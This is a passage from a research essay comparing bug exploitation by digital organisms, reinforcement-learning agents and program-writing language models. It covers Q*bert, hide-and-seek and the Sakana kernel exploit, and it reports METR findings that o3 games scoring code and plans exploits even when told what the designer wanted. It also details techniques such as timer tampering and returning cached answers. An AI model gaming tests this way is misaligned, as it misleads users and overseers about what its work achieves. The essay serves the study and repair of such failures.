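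A game continued after the player lost a life, so that networks could learn strategies that spanned several lives. One network exploited this by collecting some points, then no longer progressing through the level and waiting for an enemy to come close. It then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The network scored points for this and repeated the process.

According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player loses a life each time, but killing the enemy earns enough points for another. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that a known bug stops the game from counting the death. The trick is an unforeseen use of the game's rules if the original paper is right, but probably exploits a coding error if the later account is.

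Another network completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the cubes blinked and the score kept rising until the time limit, reaching close to a million. The previous record was around 24,000. The game's counter goes no higher than 99,999, so the counter must have restarted from zero about nine times.

The researchers worked out what the network had done by watching recordings, but they wrote that they did not know why the game responded as it did. They ran the same network 30 times, varying only the number of idle moves at the start, and it scored low in 22 games. The average was 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Those figures fit eight games of roughly 970,000 points and 22 of a few thousand, so the network either triggered the bug or did badly. The two other training runs with the same settings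 averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

The networks played on an emulator, a virtual machine that imitates the old Atari console, so the bug could have been in the emulator. Players discussed this in a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on AtariAge, a forum for old games. One player failed to reproduce the bug and suspected the emulator. A few weeks later, another reported reproducing it on his own console by following the network's route, pausing for a split second when the level ended and then moving. If he was right, the bug is in the game itself. A third player remembered seeing it years earlier without noticing the extra points. He also described the trick of luring the enemy off the pyramid and said that the death did not count, which supports the account by Lehman and colleagues.

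These recollections are informal, but they cast doubt on the BBC's statement in *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that no human player was believed to have found the tricks. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, told the BBC that the endless scoring "certainly doesn't look right", though he did not know the Atari version's code. None of these accounts identifies which lines of that code cause the bug.

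### Hide-and-seek

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 96 of the game's 240 steps, the seekers could not move and both teams' rewards were zero. The agents got no reward for using objects, but each team's progress made the other team's task harder.

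After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to climb in with ramps. After only 10 million more, the hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. At about 380 million games in total, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing on to the box and riding it to the shelter, although the researchers had thought that locking the ramps would be the last stage. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first, after 458 million games according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

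The agents could ride boxes because they moved by applying a force to themselves, which worked even when they were off the ground. If an agent held on to the box under its feet, the box moved with it. A person standing on a box cannot do this, because any push on the box pushes the person back equally.

Box riding was possible because the designers' rule for movement did not require contact with the ground. The physics engine correctly worked out the effects of the force that this rule applied, although *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, attributes box riding to a bug in the physics simulator. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This did depend on an error in the engine's handling of contact, like the collision errors that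 Karl Sims's jumpers exploited.

| Behaviour | What made it possible | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Building shelters, climbing ramps, locking ramps and boxes | Objects that agents could move, climb and lock, as intended | Ordinary use of the rules |
| Running away for ever behind a wall | An early arena without edges | Gap in the rules |
| Riding on a box | A movement force that also worked off the ground | Gap in the rules |
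| Pushing a ramp out through a wall | The engine's handling of contact | Error in the simulated physics |

The researchers stopped the hiders from running away by adding walls and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. They left box riding in the published experiment, much as Ray left parasites in Tierra. The hiders adapted by locking the boxes, but this only partly worked. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

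### Errors in a learned simulator

Programmers wrote the rules of Q\*bert and hide-and-seek, but a neural network can also learn to imitate a world from recordings of it. An agent can then train inside the imitation, often with much less computation. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, tried this with a scene from the video game Doom in which the player must survive monsters' fireballs for as long as possible. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict what would happen next, including whether the player died. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside this learned simulator.

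In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller made it disappear by moving in a particular way. This was impossible in the real game. The researchers had given the controller access to the simulator's internal state, like a player who can see into the game's memory, and they thought this access made such tricks easier to find.

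Their repair was to make the simulator less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters its predictions. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game, measuring how many time steps it survived:

| Temperature | Average in the learned simulator | Average in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
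| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent choosing actions at random lasted an average of 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with almost perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was random enough that tricks relying on exact predictions stopped working reliably, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. Too much randomness made the simulator so hard that the controller learned less.

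The results at 0.10 are weak evidence of exploitation. At that temperature the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so the controller could score highly without exploiting anything. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, because whether they vanished depended on how the controller moved.

### Recent evidence on frequency and repairs

These cases from 2018 and 2019 show that agents can exploit bugs, but not how often they do. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes for being surprising, so their collection, like the earlier one, can't be used to estimate frequency. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) gives the most relevant count for games and simulators. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking, meaning high reward without the intended result, in 21.3 per cent of them.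 The rate was 28.7 per cent in Atari games and 16.2 per cent in simulated robots.

Most of the reward hacking did not involve bugs: three categories that concern badly chosen rewards or goals made up 89.7 per cent of the cases. The remaining 10.3 per cent covered bug exploitation and two kinds of tampering with the reward, so agents can have exploited bugs in at most about 2 per cent of all episodes. That figure is a poor guide to other environments, because the researchers built three of their fifteen specifically to provoke reward hacking. For language-model agents that write code, *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports rates of between 1.9 and 20.5 per cent for individual shortcuts in its list of failures.

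Shihab and colleagues combined several repairs, which reduced reward hacking by 54.6 per cent but also lowered performance by 9.1 per cent. They expect worse results outside controlled experiments, and they give no separate figure for bugs. Other recent work describes more specific repairs, mostly without measuring how many exploits each one prevents.

One safeguard is to test the environment before learning begins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends first running simple hand-written policies, including one that does nothing and one that is known to be bad. If any policy gets an impossible result, the simulator is wrong. The book also recommends automatic checks for conditions that should always hold. In a simulation of drones that provide radio coverage, for example, such a check could catch a user connected to several drones at once. These tests take little effort,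 but a hand-written policy is unlikely to find an exploit as odd as hopping around after the end of a level.

Designers can also limit what the agent can do. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish that learned to swim in a simplified simulation of water. The simulation could not distinguish a large, slow stroke from a small, fast flutter, and an unrestricted policy settled on the flutter. Sims's evolved swimmers had exploited a different flaw by twitching small body parts. The fish's designers restricted its movements to a range in which they trusted the simulation, and the resulting policy worked on the real robot. The designers never tried the unrestricted policy on the robot, so their experiments do not show how much the restriction contributed.

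Learned simulators need other precautions, because their errors build up as they predict further ahead. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies in a learned simulator that can eventually show a robot succeeding at a task when a real robot would have failed. *WoVR* therefore starts many simulated attempts shortly before a decisive moment, so errors have less time to accumulate. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead gives less weight to stretches of simulated experience that look unreliable.

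There may be no complete cure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. If $\hat{J}$ is the expected reward in the simulator and $J$ the expected reward in reality, this means that for some policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$\hat{J}(\pi_1) > \hat{J}(\pi_2) \quad\text{but}\quad J(\pi_1) < J(\pi_2).$$

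The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. For a weaker definition of exploitation, it derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan without running into the problem. The theorem proves that a misleading pair of policies exists, but training will not necessarily find it.

Game companies have also begun to make deliberate use of agents' tendency to exploit bugs. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Electronic Arts to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. In one experiment, the agents found six exploits that resembled those human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single exploit, so the researchers trained a population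 of agents and adjusted the rewards to make them find different ones.

### What copying selects and what reward selects

In Tierra, a change spreads if it leads to more copies of the program that contains it, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour becomes more common if it brings more reward, and the agent does not have to copy anything. The flaws each can exploit therefore differ. A Tierran reproduces through the rules for memory, processor time and birth, so it can gain by exploiting them. The network that played Q\*bert could get more copies of itself only by raising its score, because the training program that made the copies was outside the game. That separation can be weaker for language-model agents with access to a real computer, some of which have tried to interfere with the software running them, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026).

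A rare success also spreads differently. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a population has an exploit that gives it a constant reproductive advantage $s$. Now compare a single agent that uses an exploit with probability $p$ and gains an extra reward $r$ each time. If training adjusts one number that controls this probability, always in the direction that increases expected reward, the average rates of change are

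$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p(1-p) \;\text{ in the population}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = r\,p^2(1-p)^2 \;\text{ in the agent}.$$

An exploit takes about as long to double in frequency from 1 in 1,000 as from 1 in 100 in the population, but in the agent the first doubling takes about ten times as long as the second, because the agent can learn from the exploit only when it happens to try it. Practical training methods rescale their adjustments, which can reduce this difference, and a rare organism can die before it reproduces, so neither formula predicts a particular run. But they suggest why a learning agent might need hundreds of millions of games to learn an exploit that depends on several unusual actions in a row.

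The Q\*bert algorithm lies between the two. It used only the ranking of the 798 networks, so a score of a million counted for no more than any other score that ranked first. According to the published weights, the best network contributed about 8 per cent of its random change to the next network, whereas a successful Tierran mutant passes on its whole program. In hide-and-seek, all the agents used the same policy, so once training had strengthened box riding, every seeker could do it. Tierra can contain hosts, parasites and hyper-parasites at the same time, but a single policy has less room for such variety, which fits the experience of Fuchs and colleagues.

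### Calling a world wrong, and noticing that it is

A simulated world can have bugs even if it sets no task, so Tierra can have them too. Q\*bert should go on to the next level whether or not anyone is training an agent on it, and a ramp should not pass through a wall that the designers meant to be solid. In both cases, the stated rules are enough to identify the bug. A learned simulator has no stated rules, but it is supposed to imitate something, so one can check it against the original. Tierra imitates no particular world and sets its organisms no task, so Ray's rules are the only standard for judging it.

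Box riding broke none of the researchers' rules, and it is harder to judge without considering what they wanted. It is a flaw if the aim is behaviour that would work in the real world, but someone designing an entertaining game might well keep it.

Having a task makes exploits easier to overlook, because a rising reward looks like success. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about agents that were learning to command small armies in the video game StarCraft II. Their rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well. When the researchers watched the agents play, they saw them running out of the area in which the agents had control. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this.

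Tierra has no reward curve that could mislead researchers or alert them to unusual behaviour, so Ray had to look at the sizes of organisms or read their code. The hide-and-seek team had a similar problem, because average reward is a poor measure of skill when both sides are improving. The team tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked, and box riding appeared as a slight increase in the movement of boxes.

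Automatic tests can detect some bugs. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, a system that combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning to explore games. Wuji found three new bugs, which the developers confirmed. It recognised them with four tests based on 1,349 earlier bugs. People had defined what counted as a bug before the search began.

### One phenomenon or two?

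There is a good case for treating all these exploits as one phenomenon. Evolution and reinforcement learning both try variations and strengthen whatever works in the world as the code implements it. For some algorithms the resemblance is exact. Chrabaszcz and colleagues show that an evolutionary method which OpenAI had used on Atari games estimates its direction of improvement in the same way as REINFORCE, an early reinforcement-learning algorithm:

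$$\nabla_\psi\,\mathbb{E}[F(\theta)] = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta)\,\nabla_\psi \log p_\psi(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is a network drawn at random from a distribution described by $\psi$, and $F(\theta)$ is its score. REINFORCE applies the same formula to randomly chosen actions. Both methods use the score regardless of how the network or agent obtained it, so a point from a bug counts as much as any other.

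Dharna and colleagues support the same view with two simulated robots. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought the robot couldn't walk if no foot ever touched the ground, but it turned over and walked on its elbows. A humanoid robot later learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The behaviours are similar, but the humanoid's training combined reinforcement learning with a search for varied behaviour that came from evolutionary computing, so the two cases are weak evidence that independent methods arrive at the same tricks.

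Reinforcement-learning agents arguably differ in kind from digital organisms because they are trained on a reward. An agent that exploits a bug usually fails to do something its designer wanted, whereas a Tierran parasite was never given a task. If an experimenter made every reward equal, training would no longer favour the exploit. Tierra has no reward to equalise, because selection there depends on reproduction itself. Bowen Baker, who helped to design hide-and-seek, told Quanta Magazine that his team was not "doing evolution", although he compared a newly learned skill to a beneficial mutation.

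The second case is persuasive, but it groups some evolved systems with the learning agents. Sims's swimmers, Feldt's brake controllers and the Q\*bert networks all evolved, but experimenters selected them by score. Tierra's parasites and 72etq belong in the other group. Avida's organisms belong in both, because they copy themselves and also earn processor time for tasks that the experimenter rewards.

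## Program-writing language models and flaws in their test systems

A program written by a language model often runs on the same computer as the code that tests it, and may be able to reach that code's memory, clock or files. GenProg's candidates, one of which deleted its answer files, had similar access, whereas the networks that played Q\*bert could affect the game only through its controls. Programs written by language models are the closest modern counterpart to digital organisms, although they usually don't copy themselves and a score decides which of them survive. The evidence for the main case below is a company's own correction, but several groups have also counted exploits over many runs, which hardly anyone has done for digital organisms.

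### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searched for faster programs for graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. These programs, called kernels, each perform one operation and run on CUDA, a platform for programming the chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes the system's work on 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. Each task was an operation written in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, and the system had to write a kernel that gave the same output in less time.

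A language model first translated the PyTorch code into a working kernel. An evolutionary search then tried to speed it up. In each round, the system showed its language models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness test, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones. It ran four new proposals and recorded their speed. The models themselves did not change during the search. They supplied the variation, as copying errors do in Tierra, and selection depended on the speed-up:

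$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{running time of the PyTorch version}}{\text{running time of the kernel}}, \quad\text{provided the outputs match.}$$

Under this rule, a kernel that passes the correctness test without doing any work has a large advantage. One matrix multiplication in the original benchmark took 0.347 milliseconds, so an empty kernel that takes 5 microseconds to start and stop would have a speed-up of about 70.

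The search found what Lange and colleagues call a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. They don't give details, but *KernelBench v0.1*, a post by the benchmark's makers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, describes a common pattern that fits. The test system runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in memory. If the test system then reads the kernel's output from the same memory, an empty kernel appears to have produced that answer. Leftover code could help an offspring in Tierra in much the same way. The flaw in Sakana's test system was a coding error, because the test was supposed to check what the kernel had calculated.

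The search could also have spread the exploit. A kernel that passed falsely would appear at the end of the list as the fastest correct example, and the models would then try to improve on it. The system also used an archive of successful kernels as examples for related tasks, so an exploit could have moved from one task to another. Lange and colleagues do not report whether either happened.

Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that before the announcement Sakana threw out early results in which the system had cheated by reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The company also checked its top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code. These checks missed the flaw, which was discovered only when a Twitter user, @main_horse, helped to test the kernels. Sakana had published a dataset of about 30,000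 kernels, so outsiders could run them without relying on the company's test system. That probably explains why the correction came within days.

The company's corrected report says the exploit worked "in a small percentage of cases", but its public statement, quoted by Halfacree, says "a number of cases". In the statement, the company also apologises and adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

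### What happened to the speed-ups

Sakana had announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations. In the February report, the kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, but the median speed-up on those tasks was only 1.52 times.

A few empty kernels could produce very large maximum speed-ups but would hardly change the median. If ten of the 186 results were false and all ten were near the top, removing them would move the median down by only five places in the ranking. The memory flaw therefore undermined the claimed speed-up of 100 much more than the median of 1.52. According to a Nikkei Asia headline preserved in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha expected corrected gains of 10 to 100 per cent, or speed-ups of 1.1 to 2. The old median is near the middle of that range.

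In September 2025 the company published results from a new version of the system. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, report an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded nearly 90 tasks they considered flawed. If both figures are plain averages, the speed-up on the excluded tasks averaged about 5 times. This was a new run with newer language models, and the drop reflects flaws in the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much of the February result depended on the memory flaw.

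The September paper gives two examples of what it calls cheating, and neither kernel avoided the correctness check. One multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix 51 times as fast as PyTorch. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so the multiplication only requires scaling each row by one number. The kernel used this shortcut, while the PyTorch version did not. The only apparent problem is that the kernel was compared with a slow program. Sakana had also advertised diagonal matrix multiplication in February among its speed-ups of 50 times or more, so that figure may have been real, though not very meaningful.

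The other kernel was 124 times as fast, on a task that applied an operation called softmax to a single number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

$$\operatorname{softmax}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

With only one number in the list, the result is always 1. The remaining steps turned that 1 into another constant, so the correct answer never depended on the data, and the kernel returned that constant directly. This is correct for the task as written. The fitness function was misspecified because the task's lengthy calculation had no effect on the answer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence later repaired tasks of this kind, but kept some other redundant operations because real programs contain them too.

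The Stanford group also suggests comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. The chip in the group's example can do at most 990 trillion per second in the number format used, so a kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds cannot have done them all. This check would expose an empty kernel, but it would miss an exploit that saved only a little time. It would also raise a false alarm over the diagonal matrix if someone counted the operations for a full multiplication.

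### Evolved programs in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, the game whose brittle instruction set Rasmussen's team had borrowed. The programs, called warriors, share 8,000 memory addresses and try to crash one another, for example by writing an instruction that kills any process that executes it. The first round searches for a warrior that can beat a given opponent, and each later round searches for one that can beat all the earlier winners together.

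At every step of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of fitness. In a duel, each gets a fitness of 1 if both survive to the end, and a warrior that kills its opponent immediately gets nearly 2. Some warriors copy themselves during a battle, but the search selects them by fitness.

Kumar and colleagues kept the brittle language but replaced random changes with edits by GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model's first warriors beat, on average, only 1.7 per cent of 294 warriors written by people. The researchers then ran a separate search against each of the 294. Some 89 per cent of the human-written warriors lost to at least one of the evolved warriors, but a single evolved warrior typically beat or tied with only 28 per cent. Searching over many rounds made warriors more versatile, and one of them beat 80 per cent of the human-written warriors.

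Some of the generated programs did use quirks of the simulated machine. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues write that they wrapped the simulator in extra code to manage "edge cases exploited by LLMs", such as numbers that grew extremely large. The simulator is written in Python, where whole numbers can grow until the computer runs out of memory. A program that started with 2 and squared the result thirty times would produce a number with more than 300 million digits. Core War's usual rules prevent this by making numbers wrap around at the size of the simulated memory, so the simulator probably had a bug.

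Kumar and colleagues do not say whether the huge numbers helped a warrior to win. Fitness depends on simulated steps, so slowing the real computer would not by itself have helped. These programs may have been a recurring malfunction, like Tierra's tiny cells, and the appendix gives no count of them. The winners described in *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary for general readers, bombed the memory, copied themselves and ran many processes at once, which are tactics that human players also use.

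### How often coding models exploit their tests

*SOL-ExecBench* gives the clearest count for graphics kernels. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) is a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits. Its makers used automatic checks and a language model that read the code, and rejected 589 submissions by coding agents, or 14.5 per cent of the total:

| What the kernel did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
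|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Changed the functions that measured its running time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved a correct answer and returned it during the timed run | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The largest group is also the most debatable, since programmers often give up some precision for speed. Excluding this group, the rate is about 8 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only what the checks caught.

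The rate also varies widely between sets of tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's model o3 tried to exploit flaws in its tests in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a collection of programming and research tasks. On another collection, RE-Bench, such attempts were more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30 per cent of runs, and on one task they occurred in every run. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder. If access to the code was the reason, it is an important difference from Tierra. A language model can look for a quirk by reading the code, whereas a lineage in Tierra can come to use one only after a mutation happens to trigger it.

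METR found the attempts by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a monitoring model read the records. People then reviewed the flagged cases. In a comparison on runs by an older model, two cases were found by both methods, two only by the monitoring model, and one only by inspecting scores. If the methods miss cases independently, the expected total is $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$, one more than the five found. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but METR also thinks its counts may be much too low.

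*ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes exploits easy to detect by using coding tasks with no legitimate solution, so any pass must come from an exploit. Leading models often passed, and stronger ones generally passed more often. These tasks only measure what models do when honest work cannot succeed, and models might behave better when it can. But the result suggests that greater ability alone will not stop models from exploiting tests.

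In many coding tasks, an agent receives an old version of a real software project and must fix a fault that the project's programmers fixed later. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates what happens when the project's later history remains in the copy, where the agent can find the programmers' solution without working it out. As with Sakana's kernels, the environment's builders had failed to remove an answer that an earlier process left behind.

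### Whether models recognise an exploit as unwanted

Ray could express his intentions to his organisms only in code. A language model given a programming task also receives an English description of what the program should do, so it can often determine whether a solution is what the task's author wanted, which no Tierran could do.

In one METR test, o3 had to write a fast kernel, and it wrote a program that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. METR then asked the model ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were in line with what users wanted.

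An answer given afterwards is weak evidence about the original decision, because the question may have prompted the judgement. The model's written reasoning is more useful. OpenAI ran a METR-designed classifier on the reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries and shared the 15 most suspicious cases with METR, which found reasoning about exploits similar to what the model had said openly in its output. The kernel that returned the existing answer also had comments explaining how it worked. However, Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments in their evolved warriors may be wrong, so a researcher still has to run the code.

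Telling o3 what a task's designer wanted did little to stop it from planning exploits. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times, counting how often the model's first response contained a plan to exploit the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces some of the results. The model planned an exploit in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and 19 of 20 when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer had probably intended. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. These figures come from one task and one model from 2025, so later models may respond differently.

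METR mentions a more charitable explanation, that a model may treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. This is not absurd, since a sensible programmer might also have filled in the constant in the softmax kernel. But it poorly explains the cases in which the model wrote that the user would not want the result.

Intent also affects what researchers count as an exploit. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers. METR counted these attempts because training might have instilled the habit. In Tierra, an instruction that refers to something that doesn't exist is just an error, not an exploit. With a language model, researchers have to check both for flaws in the environment and for the model's tendency to look for them, because either can occur without the other.

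### Repairing the test or the model

Since the model can recognise many exploits, one could train it to avoid them by penalising every exploit a monitor detects. METR advises against relying on this, because the penalty also favours exploits the monitor misses. Charles Ofria's isolated test in Avida had the same weakness. METR prefers to use the monitor to find flaws and then patch the scoring program. Patching removes the advantage of an exploit without rewarding concealment, but only for flaws that somebody has found. The Stanford group reports that new exploits keep appearing after it patches the old ones and are often harder to detect.

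To fix the flaws, Sakana built a new test system that varies the inputs and measures running time in several ways. The system can also test kernels on input sizes that the search did not use. In the September experiments, some kernels for simple operations lost part of their speed advantage on unfamiliar sizes. These kernels were correct but had adapted too closely to the test conditions, which tests on the original inputs alone would not have revealed.

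Repairs to a test suite also need testing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a procedure in which one program writes faulty solutions that pass a task's tests, another writes additional tests to block them, and a language model judges whether the new tests work. The researchers then ran each new test on the correct solution, which it should accept, and on the faulty one, which it should reject. Of the 61 approvals by the judge that this check could confirm or refute, 30 were wrong. The judge reported that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but only one had.
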